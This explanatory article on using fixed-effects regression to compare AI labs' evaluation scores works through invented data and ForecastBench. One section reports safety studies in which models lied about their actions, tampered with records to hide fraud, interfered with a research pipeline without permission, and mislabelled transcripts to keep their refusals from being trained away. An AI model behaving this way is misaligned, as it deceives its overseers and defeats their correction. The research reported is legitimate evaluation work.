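# Adjusting comparisons between AI labs for task difficulty with fixed-effects regression and lab interaction terms

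## Why average scores can mislead when labs are compared

Fixed-effects regression is a statistical method for comparing groups that worked under different conditions. In AI evaluation, analysts can use it to compare AI labs whose models answered prompts of unequal difficulty. They estimate one constant, called a *fixed effect*, for each model or lab and one for each kind of prompt. Extra constants, called *interaction terms*, measure how much better or worse a lab does on one kind of prompt than expected from its overall strength and the difficulty of the prompts.

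Leaderboards and release announcements usually report an average score, which mixes the strength of a lab's models with the difficulty of the prompts they answered and any advantage the lab has on particular kinds of prompt.

### Labs, prompts and scores

A *lab* is an organisation that develops models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. One lab may have several *models*, or trained systems, in the same comparison. A *prompt* is a question or task given to a model. A *prompt category* is a group of prompts that the analyst treats together, such as those that share a subject or a level of risk, or those that make up a whole *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers.

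The simplest marking rule gives each answer a *score* of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing safety, security and privacy, uses this rule and defines a model's performance as the sum of its scores divided by the number of prompts. Multiplying this average by 100 gives the success rate as a percentage.

The following invented dataset has three labs with one model each. Lab B published the medicine benchmark.

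| Success rate (%) | Coding | Medicine | Law | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 82 | 56 | 42 | 60 |
| Lab B | 66 | 58 | 26 | 50 |
| Lab C | 62 | 36 | 22 | 40 |
| Average of the labs | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Every lab does best in coding and worst in law. When the three categories count equally, Lab A leads Lab B by 10 percentage points.

### How the mix of prompts reverses a ranking

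Now suppose that the labs answer different prompts, 100 each. Lab A's model gets 20 coding, 20 medicine and 60 law prompts, while Lab B's gets 60, 20 and 20. Their expected averages are:

- Lab A: 0.20 × 82 + 0.20 × 56 + 0.60 × 42 = 52.8%
- Lab B: 0.60 × 66 + 0.20 × 58 + 0.20 × 26 = 56.4%

Lab B comes out 3.6 points ahead, although neither model has changed. On Lab B's easier mix of prompts, Lab A would have averaged 68.8% and led by 12.4 points. Lab A's large share of law prompts lowers its average by 16 points, which is more than that lead.

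Statisticians call the extreme form of this *Simpson's paradox*, where one group leads in every category but trails overall. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes a test question about a university department that admits a smaller share of its applicants than another department, yet admits a larger share of both the science and the humanities applicants. This happens because the two departments draw different mixes of applicants. The invented labs don't quite show the paradox, because Lab B leads in medicine by 2 points. They do show it if the medicine prompts are removed, since Lab A then leads by 16 points in both coding and law but averages 52% against Lab B's 56%.

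Benchmarks with similar names can cover very different subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject. The English version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A gap between one model's English score and another's Korean score could come from the mix of subjects as easily as from the models or the languages.

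Giving every model the same prompts removes the unfairness in difficulty, since a hard prompt is then hard for everyone, but the ranking still depends on the mix of prompts. If the invented labs all answer the same prompts, Lab B overtakes Lab A once medicine makes up more than eight ninths of them. This happens only because the gap between the two labs is different in medicine, since a shift in difficulty that affected both labs equally could not change their order.

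Model rankings often change from one subject to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 models with openly available weights and found that in 29.5% of pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports. Chance explains some of these reversals, but none can be explained by a subject being harder for all models by the same amount. Across four different subject mixes for a 1,000-question test, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean.

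Models from the same lab sometimes share a strength in a particular kind of task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Roughly 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Because each vote compares answers to the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty largely cancels out, so this looks like a strength of Anthropic's models in a category too small to move the overall ranking much.

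An older case shows the same problem within a single benchmark. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan recalled that Google's PaLM scored 69.6% on MMLU against 65% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, although the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. Differences in test settings can also mislead. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, using a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Chan noted that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same settings as its rivals. When settings differ only between labs, regression on the scores cannot separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the lab.

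### Regression on indicator variables

Regression models each score as a sum of constants plus an error. The usual method, *ordinary least squares*, finds the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. An *indicator variable* equals 1 for answers in a group and 0 for all others, so the constant it multiplies applies only to that group.

Take the 200 answers from Labs A and B in the example above and write

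score = *a* + *b* × (1 for Lab A, 0 for Lab B) + error.

Least squares sets *a* to Lab B's average, 56.4%, and *b* to the difference between the labs, −3.6 points. A regression with only lab indicators therefore reproduces the misleading averages exactly. Adding indicators for medicine and law makes *b* measure the gap between labs within the same category, and *b* becomes positive. Coding is the baseline and needs no indicator, because an answer with 0 for both medicine and law must be a coding answer.

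The same coding works for finer descriptions of a prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes each prompt with ten indicators, one per category, and uses a prompt with all ten at 0 as the baseline.

### Standard errors and 95% confidence intervals

A success rate also depends on which prompts are in the test. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would settle at with unlimited prompts of the same kind. For a success rate *p* from *n* independent answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If Lab A's 56% in medicine came from 100 prompts, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44/100), or about 5 percentage points, and halving it would take 400 prompts.

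A *95% confidence interval* runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 46% to 66%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. With 100 separate prompts for each lab, Lab B's 2-point lead in medicine has a standard error of 7 points and an interval from −12 to +16, so that many prompts is too few to determine which lab is better at medicine.

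The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Adding ten thousand prompts in the same uneven proportions would narrow the interval around Lab B's 3.6-point overall lead, but the lead would be just as misleading. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which is false when, for example, several answers come from the same prompt.

### Two questions about one score

A lab's score in a category depends on how hard the category is for every lab and on whether that lab does unusually well in it. Lab B scores 58% in medicine and 26% in law. Most of that difference comes from the difficulty of the categories, since the other two labs also do worse in law. But Lab B trails Lab A by 16 points in both coding and law and leads it in medicine, where Lab B published the benchmark. One possible explanation is an *own-benchmark advantage*, the interaction between a lab and a benchmark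 from the same lab.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced the second question in the summer of 2025, when each lab tested the other's public models with its own internal safety evaluations. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model keeps to the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. Human testers found the test conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to every other model. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI said was expected because the examples targeted its own models. A lab's models can therefore be at a disadvantage on its own benchmark, since other labs' models should look good on a test built from its models' failures.

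The scheming tests had a similar history. They consist of 13 simulated tasks that tempt a model to act against its instructions or lie about what it did, and OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model. The designers had developed almost all of the tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, chiefly o3-mini. The two labs' models scored almost the same. If the tasks were harder for OpenAI's models, those models would do better than the other lab's on neutral tasks, but we can't tell by how much from tasks that all have the same origin.

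A third test was biased in the opposite direction. It used 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models. After reviewing the errors by hand, OpenAI attributed most of that gap to its automatic grader, which tended to mark nuanced refusals as failures and did so more often for Claude. The exercise had three different lab-specific effects, and averaging the tests would have mixed them with the models' actual behaviour.

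Anthropic made a related point in its half of the exercise, writing that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" (quoted in VentureBeat). Each design choice can suit one lab's models better than another's. In 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two labs were close to a new agreement, so the exercise may be repeated.

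### One lab's comparison of six

A larger comparison from Anthropic's alignment team and outside collaborators makes the problem visible in numbers. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models from six labs in simulated jobs where they worked as autonomous agents and had chances to do harm. In the fraud scenario a startup founder asks the agent to help hide a payment from investors, and a run counts against the model if it tampers with company records. In the pipeline scenario the agent works on an AI research project to which it has objected, and a run counts if it blocks or alters the experiment without permission, openly or in secret. Each model had 20 runs per scenario. Twelve models took part in both, and adding up their runs by lab gives this table:

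| Lab (models) | Fraud: tampered with records | Pipeline: intervened without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 39 of 100 (39%) |
| OpenAI (2) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| xAI (1) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek (1) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Moonshot AI (1) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

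Across all twelve models, the two scenarios produced bad behaviour in 44% and 42% of runs, so by that measure they are about equally difficult. But xAI's model has the second-highest rate in one scenario and the lowest in the other, and Google DeepMind's two models move almost as far in the opposite direction. Nearly all the differences of interest here are interactions between lab and scenario, which the averages hide.

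Chance does not explain swings of that size, but it does make smaller differences harder to judge. Lynch and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, which still work when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. The simple formula would give a standard error of zero for a rate of exactly 0 or 100%. For a model with 13 bad runs out of 20, the interval is 43% to 82%, and for a model with none, it is 0% to 16%. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but too few to rank models by rate.

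The researchers have a second reason for not ranking the models. They found each scenario by trying versions on particular models until something went wrong, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for the fraud scenario, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the pipeline one. They say this makes rates across models "biased by adverse selection". Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 pipeline runs and tampered with records in 6 of 20 fraud runs. Either a scenario tuned to catch it or a real tendency to interfere with research it objects to would produce that pattern. Tuning doesn't fully explain the rates, however, because Opus 4.5 was a main target in both scenarios and had only 2 bad runs in the first and 8 in the second.

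The same team also asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt warned that a truthful label would train such refusals away, five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other labs. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and they did not search equally for what might sway the other models. They put more trust in comparing each model with itself. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 74.4% of calls under that warning and 3.3% when the warning applied to the opposite label. Both figures come from the same model and transcripts, so the model's general tendency to make labelling errors cancels out. The gap between Claude and the other labs' models still depends on which transcripts the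 researchers picked.

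## Separating category difficulty from model strength with an additive model

An additive model describes each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + category effect + error

The model effect is how far an AI model scores above or below the average of the models compared. The category effect is how far scores in a category are above or below the average across categories, so a positive effect means an easy category. The equation has no term for particular combinations of model and category, so if one model leads another by 10 points in coding, the equation predicts a 10-point lead in law as well. Each lab in the invented dataset has a single model, so "lab effect" and "model effect" mean the same thing there.

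### Fixing the zero point

The scores cannot determine all the constants in the equation. Adding 5 to every lab effect and subtracting 5 from every category effect leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the two versions fit any data equally well. The analyst has to choose a version by convention.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, writes the same equation for AI systems that predict future events, and makes each set of effects sum to zero. The other common convention fixes one effect in each set at zero and measures the rest from there, as with the coding baseline earlier. For the invented dataset the two conventions give:

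| Convention | Constant | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Coding | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each set sums to zero | 50 | +10 | 0 | −10 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Lab A and coding fixed at zero | 80 | 0 | −10 | −20 | 0 | −20 | −40 |

Both rows predict 30% for Lab B in law (50 + 0 − 20, or 80 − 10 − 40), and both put Lab A 10 points ahead of Lab B. Only differences within a set can be interpreted without knowing the convention. Under the sum-to-zero convention, adding a fourth lab that averaged 80% would raise the overall mean to 57.5% and cut Lab A's effect from +10 to +2.5, even though Lab A's model had not changed.

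### Estimating the effects and finding the leftovers

Least squares estimates the lab and category effects together. When every lab answers the same number of prompts in every category, the effect of a lab or category is its average minus the overall mean (60 − 50 = +10 for Lab A and 70 − 50 = +20 for coding).

Adding the effects back together gives the scores that the additive model predicts. The leftover, in brackets, is the actual score minus the prediction.

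| | Coding | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 80 (+2) | 60 (−4) | 40 (+2) |
| Lab B | 70 (−4) | 50 (+8) | 30 (−4) |
| Lab C | 60 (+2) | 40 (−4) | 20 (+2) |

The largest leftover is Lab B's in medicine, the category where it published the benchmark. Because the leftovers must sum to zero in every row and column, one unusual score changes the leftovers in all nine cells. Lab A's −4 in medicine therefore does not necessarily mean that Lab A is weak there.

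Squaring the effects and the leftovers shows how much of the variation each accounts for. In the invented table, categories account for 76%, labs for 19% and leftovers for 5%. Murphy did the same calculation for 12 configurations of a forecasting system that each answered 400 questions five times. Questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation and configurations for 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% combines differences between repeated runs with any tendency of particular configurations to do well on particular questions. With proportions like these, two systems' scores on different questions could easily differ more because of the questions than because of the systems.

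### When labs answer different mixes of prompts

In the uneven evaluation, Lab A answers 20 coding, 20 medicine and 60 law prompts, while Lab B answers 60, 20 and 20. Simple averages no longer separate category difficulty from model strength. Most of the law answers come from Lab A, which is stronger in law, so the average law score makes law look easier than it is. Most of the coding answers come from Lab B, which makes coding look harder than it is.

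The way out is to estimate each set of effects while allowing for the other. Murphy does this by alternating. Start with lab effects of zero and average the scores in each category. Subtract those category averages from the scores and average what remains for each lab, which gives a first estimate of the lab effects. Then subtract the lab effects from the original scores, average by category again, and continue until the numbers stop moving. For Labs A and B the rounds go as follows:

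| Round | Coding level | Medicine level | Law level | Lab A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 38.0 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 72.3 | 57.0 | 35.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 72.8 | 57.0 | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| Limit | 72.9 | 57.0 | 35.1 | 11.5 |

Regression software usually solves for all the constants directly and reaches the same limit. Lab B was 3.6 points ahead in the raw averages.

Some evaluations stop after the first round. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which compares AI forecasting systems that did not all answer the same questions, subtracts each question's average error from every system's error on that question. This removes all the difficulty when every system answers every question, but only part of it when participation is uneven, because a question's average also depends on which systems answered it. In the invented example, stopping after one round would understate Lab A's lead by 2.3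 points.

Psychologists who design exams have the same problem when students take different exams. They usually use item response theory (IRT), which estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. *An IRT forecasting model* applies the theory to forecasting, on the grounds that a person's average score depends partly on which events they chose to forecast.

### The weights inside the regression

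Lab A's 11.5-point lead is a weighted average of its leads in the three categories. For two labs, least squares gives each category the weight *n*<sub>A</sub>*n*<sub>B</sub>/(*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>), where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of prompts Labs A and B answered in that category.

| Category | Lab A's prompts | Lab B's prompts | Weight | Lab A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
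| Coding | 20 | 60 | 15 | +16 |
| Medicine | 20 | 20 | 10 | −2 |
| Law | 60 | 20 | 15 | +16 |

The result is (15 × 16 + 10 × (−2) + 15 × 16)/40 = 11.5. Equal weights would give 10.

The formula gives more weight to categories where the gap between the two labs is estimated more precisely. If single answers are equally noisy across labs and categories, the variance of the gap is proportional to 1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>, and the weight is the inverse of that sum. The weight is always below the smaller of the two counts, so a thousand answers from one lab add little if the other lab gave only ten. A category that only one lab answered has a weight of zero.

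If the additive model were exactly right, the true gap between the labs would be the same in every category, and the weights would affect only the precision of the estimate. But Lab A leads by 16 points in two categories and trails by 2 in medicine, so the weights change the estimate itself. Suppose each lab's model had answered 300 medicine prompts, perhaps because medical questions were easy to collect. Medicine's weight would rise to 150, and Lab A's overall lead would shrink to 1 point.

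An analyst who wants the categories to count equally can estimate the gap in each one and average the three. In the original example, this increases the standard error by less than 2%. A law firm choosing a model would sensibly put most of the weight on law. The number of prompts available in each category is rarely a good basis for choosing the weights.

Near-duplicate benchmarks have the same effect as extra prompts. Suppose someone adds a second medicine benchmark with almost the same questions, and every lab gets the same score on it as on the first. A regression on the table of success rates, with one row per lab and benchmark, then gives Lab A a lead of (16 − 2 − 2 + 16)/4 = 7 points over Lab B instead of 10, even though the second benchmark adds no new information about the labs. In a regression on single answers with the uneven counts, another 20 prompts per lab would cut the lead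 from 11.5 to 8.8 points, whether the analyst treats the two benchmarks as one category or two. The analyst can avoid this by deciding how much medicine should count before combining the benchmarks.

### Comparing labs that share no prompts

The regression can compare two labs only if shared categories link them. Suppose Lab A answers only law prompts and scores 42%, while Lab C answers only coding prompts and scores 62%. Lab C might be 20 points stronger and the categories equally hard, or Lab A might be 20 points stronger and coding 40 points easier than law. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly. Many programs will still print an answer because they silently drop one of the constants they cannot estimate.

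A third lab with scores in both categories can link the other two. Lab B scores 66% in coding and 26% in law, so coding is 40 points easier for Lab B. If the same holds for Lab C, it would score 22% in law, 20 points behind Lab A. This matches the full table, where Lab A leads Lab C by 20 points in every category. Several labs can also form a chain if each shares a category with the next. If the analysis has a separate effect for each prompt, each lab must share prompts with the next, not just a category.

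The chain works only if the score difference between categories is the same for the linking lab as for the others. Suppose Lab C is tested on medicine prompts instead of coding prompts and scores 36%. Lab B scores 58% in medicine and 26% in law, a difference of 32 points, whereas the difference for Labs A and C is 14. The regression now predicts 4% for Lab C in law and puts Lab A 38 points ahead of Lab C, which is 18 points too many. The whole error comes from Lab B's unusually good result on its own benchmark, even though the comparison is between Labs A and C. The additive model fits these four scores exactly, so there are no residuals to reveal the error.

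Comparing labs through a chain also adds sampling error. If each score comes from 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the gap between Labs A and C is about 6.4 points when both answer law prompts, and about 9.5 points when we compare them through the medicine chain.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, depends on such links. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *ForecastBench* as a regularly updated set of questions about future events. Human and AI forecasters give the probability that each event will happen. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

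Every two weeks the benchmark issues 250 *dataset questions*, generated from sources such as stock prices and temperature records, and 250 *market questions* from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute first ranked forecasters by raw Brier score, which was fair while they all answered the same questions. But new models kept arriving, and the human comparison group answered only once, in July 2024. This group consists of *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments.

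In October 2025 the institute switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe as a way to compare forecasters who answered completely different questions. The formula for one question is

adjusted score = raw Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For example, if the average difficulty is 0.08, a forecaster who scores 0.15 on a hard question with a difficulty of 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.03. Another who scores 0.05 on an easy question with a difficulty of 0.02 gets 0.11 and ranks behind the first, despite the better raw score.

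An additive model with one effect per forecaster and one per question, which economists call *two-way fixed effects*, estimates the difficulty of dataset questions. For market questions, the main leaderboard, called the tournament, measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The tournament allows search, tools and other aids. The baseline leaderboard, for models without these aids, uses two-way fixed effects for market questions too.

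Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked the institute why the two boards differ. It replied that tournament systems have tools, so the market price on the due date is a suitable standard for them, whereas baseline models are at a disadvantage against it. It also plans to retire the baseline board. According to Dominus, the institute's technical report, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, gives the further reason that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it.

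Difficulty estimates from a joint regression can change whenever new forecasts come in, while the market's error is final once the outcome is known. Dominus compared the published difficulties of 2,987 market questions over five days in August 2026. All of them changed on the baseline board, and none changed on the tournament board.

The institute tested the adjustment by simulation, where the true ranking of the forecasters is known. As Dominus reports the results, these were the Spearman correlations between the true ranking and the ranking under each scoring rule (1 means identical order):

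| Scoring rule | Rank correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer Score | 0.81 |
| Absolute Brier Skill Score | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Metaculus's Peer Score compares a forecast with the other forecasts on the same question, while a Brier Skill Score compares it with a reference forecast. The Peer Score probably loses accuracy for the same reason as the one-round adjustment above, since a forecaster looks worse when compared with strong forecasters. Some of the simulated scenarios deliberately used questions whose difficulty for the market differed from their difficulty for the forecasters, so the ranking of the rules is fairly informative, though the exact correlations depend on how closely the simulated forecasters resemble real ones.

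Two other decisions limit the influence of question counts. The overall score is the plain average of the dataset score and the market score, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 dataset questions. The institute also waits 50 days before listing a new model, because it found that a reliable estimate takes about that long.

### How much the choice of link matters

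GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the leaderboard at the time, had an adjusted score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak here because the two had no questions in common, so their comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

Murphy's results give an idea of how much such an extrapolation can vary. They use the *Brier Index*, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50. The table shows unadjusted scores from two ForecastBench rounds in autumn 2025. BLF is Murphy's own system, and the simple baseline combines market prices with historical frequencies.

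| System | October round | November round |
|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Cassi | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| Simple baseline | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | no entry |
| Foresight-32B | no entry | 69.3 |

Grok's raw score is 1.2 points above Foresight's, but comparing them requires knowing how much easier the November round was. BLF gained 3.0 points between rounds, the baseline gained 1.8 and Cassi lost 0.2. Grok's lead is therefore 4.2 points if we adjust by BLF's change, 3.0 by the baseline's and 1.0 by Cassi's. An additive model fitted to the eight scores in the table averages these three estimates and gives 2.7. Chance could account for much of the difference between them, since the 95% intervals around these systems' scores extend two to three points each way. Even so, the published lead would depend heavily on which systems happened to enter both rounds.

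Murphy avoids chains by comparing systems only on questions that both answered. BLF leads Grok by 2.8 points if BLF's score covers both rounds and by 1.4 on the October questions alone. However, this approach cannot compare Grok with Foresight.

### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill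 because they often concern novel, one-off events. The institute warned that the comparison relied on "a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time".

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, had already objected to the extrapolation. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, noted that people and machines had answered different questions, and that developers now knew the types of dataset question in advance. The additive model has no term for this advance knowledge, so if developers have prepared newer models for a type of question, the regression counts the benefit as model strength.

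*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the parity claim, added that the institute had not dealt with copying. Tournament prompts include a market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus examined what the market score measures, using 423,396 forecasts on resolved questions. The tournament board defines the difficulty of a market question as the market's own error, so the adjusted score, before the average difficulty is added back, is the forecaster's error minus the market's. The superforecasters' raw score on their 57 questions was 0.0830, which beat the market's 0.1003 by 0.0173. Cassi beat the market by 0.0220. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi and the superforecasters passed an uncorrected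 test, which Dominus defends because other people had already singled them out.

This way of measuring difficulty uses the market to link 2024 and 2026. That is fair if a forecaster's edge over the market does not depend on question difficulty, but Dominus found that it does. When the market's squared error rose by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.674, so a forecaster with harder questions would tend to get a score that overstates their skill.

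That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the market gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster gives it 10%. If the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.90 and the forecaster's is 0.81. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.0025 and 0.01. The less confident forecaster therefore scores better than the market whenever the outcome is a surprise, even if 5% was the right probability.

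A second check by Dominus avoids this problem because it sorts questions by how close the market price was to 50%, which is known before the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market on questions priced closest to 50%. The difference between the groups closest to and farthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' edge, but it was only 0.013 among the 90 entries that were not significantly worse than the market. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions raised their edge from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

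So the adjustment is not neutral in general, but this flaw barely affects the disputed comparison. The small human sample matters much more. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, and Cassi's lead over them is 0.0047.

Dominus also found that the published index drifts. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts and the difficulty of their questions did not change. The score fell because the average difficulty in the formula rose by 36.9% as more questions resolved. Adding the same constant to everyone's Brier score preserves the order and the gaps between scores, but the square root in the Brier Index then compresses those gaps.

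The choice of constant also changes the ratios between scores. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', based on adjusted Brier scores of roughly 0.059 and 0.039. With the August constant and the same forecasts, it would have been about a third larger. As with the lab effects in the invented dataset, only the differences don't depend on the arbitrary zero point.

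The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which people and current systems would answer the same questions. Good Judgment replied that the results of another one-off round would also go out of date, and proposed a continuing contest in which forecasters update their answers.

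## Choosing which fixed effects to include

Evaluation data usually include variables besides the model and the category, such as the individual prompt, the benchmark, the lab, the model's release date, the grader that marked the answer and the *test harness* (the software that runs the model, gives it tools and carries out its actions). An analyst can add a fixed effect for any of these.

Adding fixed effects for a set of groups limits the regression to comparisons within each group. With prompt fixed effects, for instance, it compares labs only on the same prompt. This controls for anything that is constant within a group, even if nobody measured it, but the regression can no longer estimate the effects of those constant factors.

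### Prompts, categories and benchmarks

A category effect removes the average difficulty of a category but treats all prompts in it as equally hard. If Lab A's 60 law prompts were harder than Lab B's 20, the regression would count the extra difficulty against Lab A. Prompt effects solve this, but a prompt that only one lab answered then adds nothing to the comparison between labs.

Prompt effects also absorb category effects. Each prompt belongs to one category (statisticians say prompts are *nested* in categories), so the law prompts' effects already include the difficulty of law. To estimate how hard law is, an analyst can leave out the category effects and average the law prompts' effects afterwards.

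When every lab answers every prompt equally often, category fixed effects and prompt fixed effects give the same estimated gap between labs, and the choice between them affects only the standard errors.

On some tasks, every model gets the same score. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two harnesses, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. All 16 combinations of model and harness got the same score on 731 of the tasks. Least squares counts these tasks as ties, which pull the average gap between models towards zero. A logistic regression with task effects drops any task that every model passes or every model fails.

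A benchmark effect removes everything that applies to all of a benchmark's prompts, including the benchmark's difficulty, marking rules and time limits. It therefore cannot show whether scores are low because the questions are hard or because the marking is strict. Differences between benchmarks are often large. In Shi and colleagues' data, they accounted for 75% of the variation that models and harnesses did not explain.

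Some models do especially well on particular benchmarks, and benchmark effects do not remove this interaction. In an analysis of five models on four safety benchmarks, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 59% of the variance to it. Five models are too few to measure that share precisely, but an interaction that large could easily change which model looks safest.

### Models and labs

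A model effect removes a model's overall strength and everything else that is fixed about it, including its lab, release date and size. Because each model belongs to one lab, a regression with model effects cannot also estimate separate lab effects.

A regression with lab effects instead of model effects averages over each lab's models, so the result depends on which models are included. In Shi and colleagues' estimates, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5.0 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but averaging the three models from each lab puts Anthropic 13.6 points ahead. Much of the increase comes from the small GPT-5-nano, which scores 34.5 points below GPT-5.4, whereas Anthropic's weakest model is only 17.9 points below Opus. Model effects are better for comparing each lab's best model.

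A regression can estimate an interaction between lab and category even when it includes both prompt and model fixed effects. In the invented dataset, Lab B trails Lab A by 16 points in coding and leads it by 2 in medicine. Easier medicine prompts would raise both labs' medicine scores equally, and a stronger Lab B model would raise its scores equally in both categories. Neither change would affect the 18-point difference between −16 and +2, which is the interaction. However, with one model per lab, we cannot tell from the data whether the relative advantage in medicine belongs to Lab B or only to that model.

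### A regression with model and item effects

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, studied tasks in which the instruction, the source text and the required answer could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. They wrote 90 base items and made all 27 language versions of each, which gave 2,430 prompts. Twenty models answered all of them. An answer scored 1 if it had the right meaning, language and format, and 0 otherwise. The regression was

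score = constant + instruction language + text language + answer language + model effect + item effect + error.

This is a *linear probability model*, which means ordinary least squares applied to a 0/1 outcome, so the coefficients are differences in the probability of success. English is the baseline language.

| Change from English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | +1.1 points | −0.7 points |
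| Source text | +2.9 points | +2.1 points |
| Required answer | −10.8 points | −11.3 points |

In both cases, the 95% interval for answer language runs from about −15 to −7 points, so answer language clearly matters most.

The regression includes a fixed effect for each of the 90 base items rather than for each of the 2,430 prompts. Each prompt has only one answer language, so the regression could not have estimated language effects if it had included prompt effects.

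In Zhan and colleagues' study, every model answered every version of every item, so differences between models or items could not explain the result. They present the regression as a check on this, but all six coefficients equal the differences between the raw averages. For example, models succeeded on 81.9% of prompts that required an English answer and 71.1% of those that required a Spanish one, a difference of 10.8 points. Model and item effects would have changed these estimates only if some answers had been missing.

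### Graders

A grader effect adjusts for each grader's general leniency. Estimating it requires at least two graders whose work overlaps. If one grader marks everything, its leniency shifts all scores equally and cancels out of comparisons. If each benchmark has its own grader, the benchmark effect absorbs the differences in leniency.

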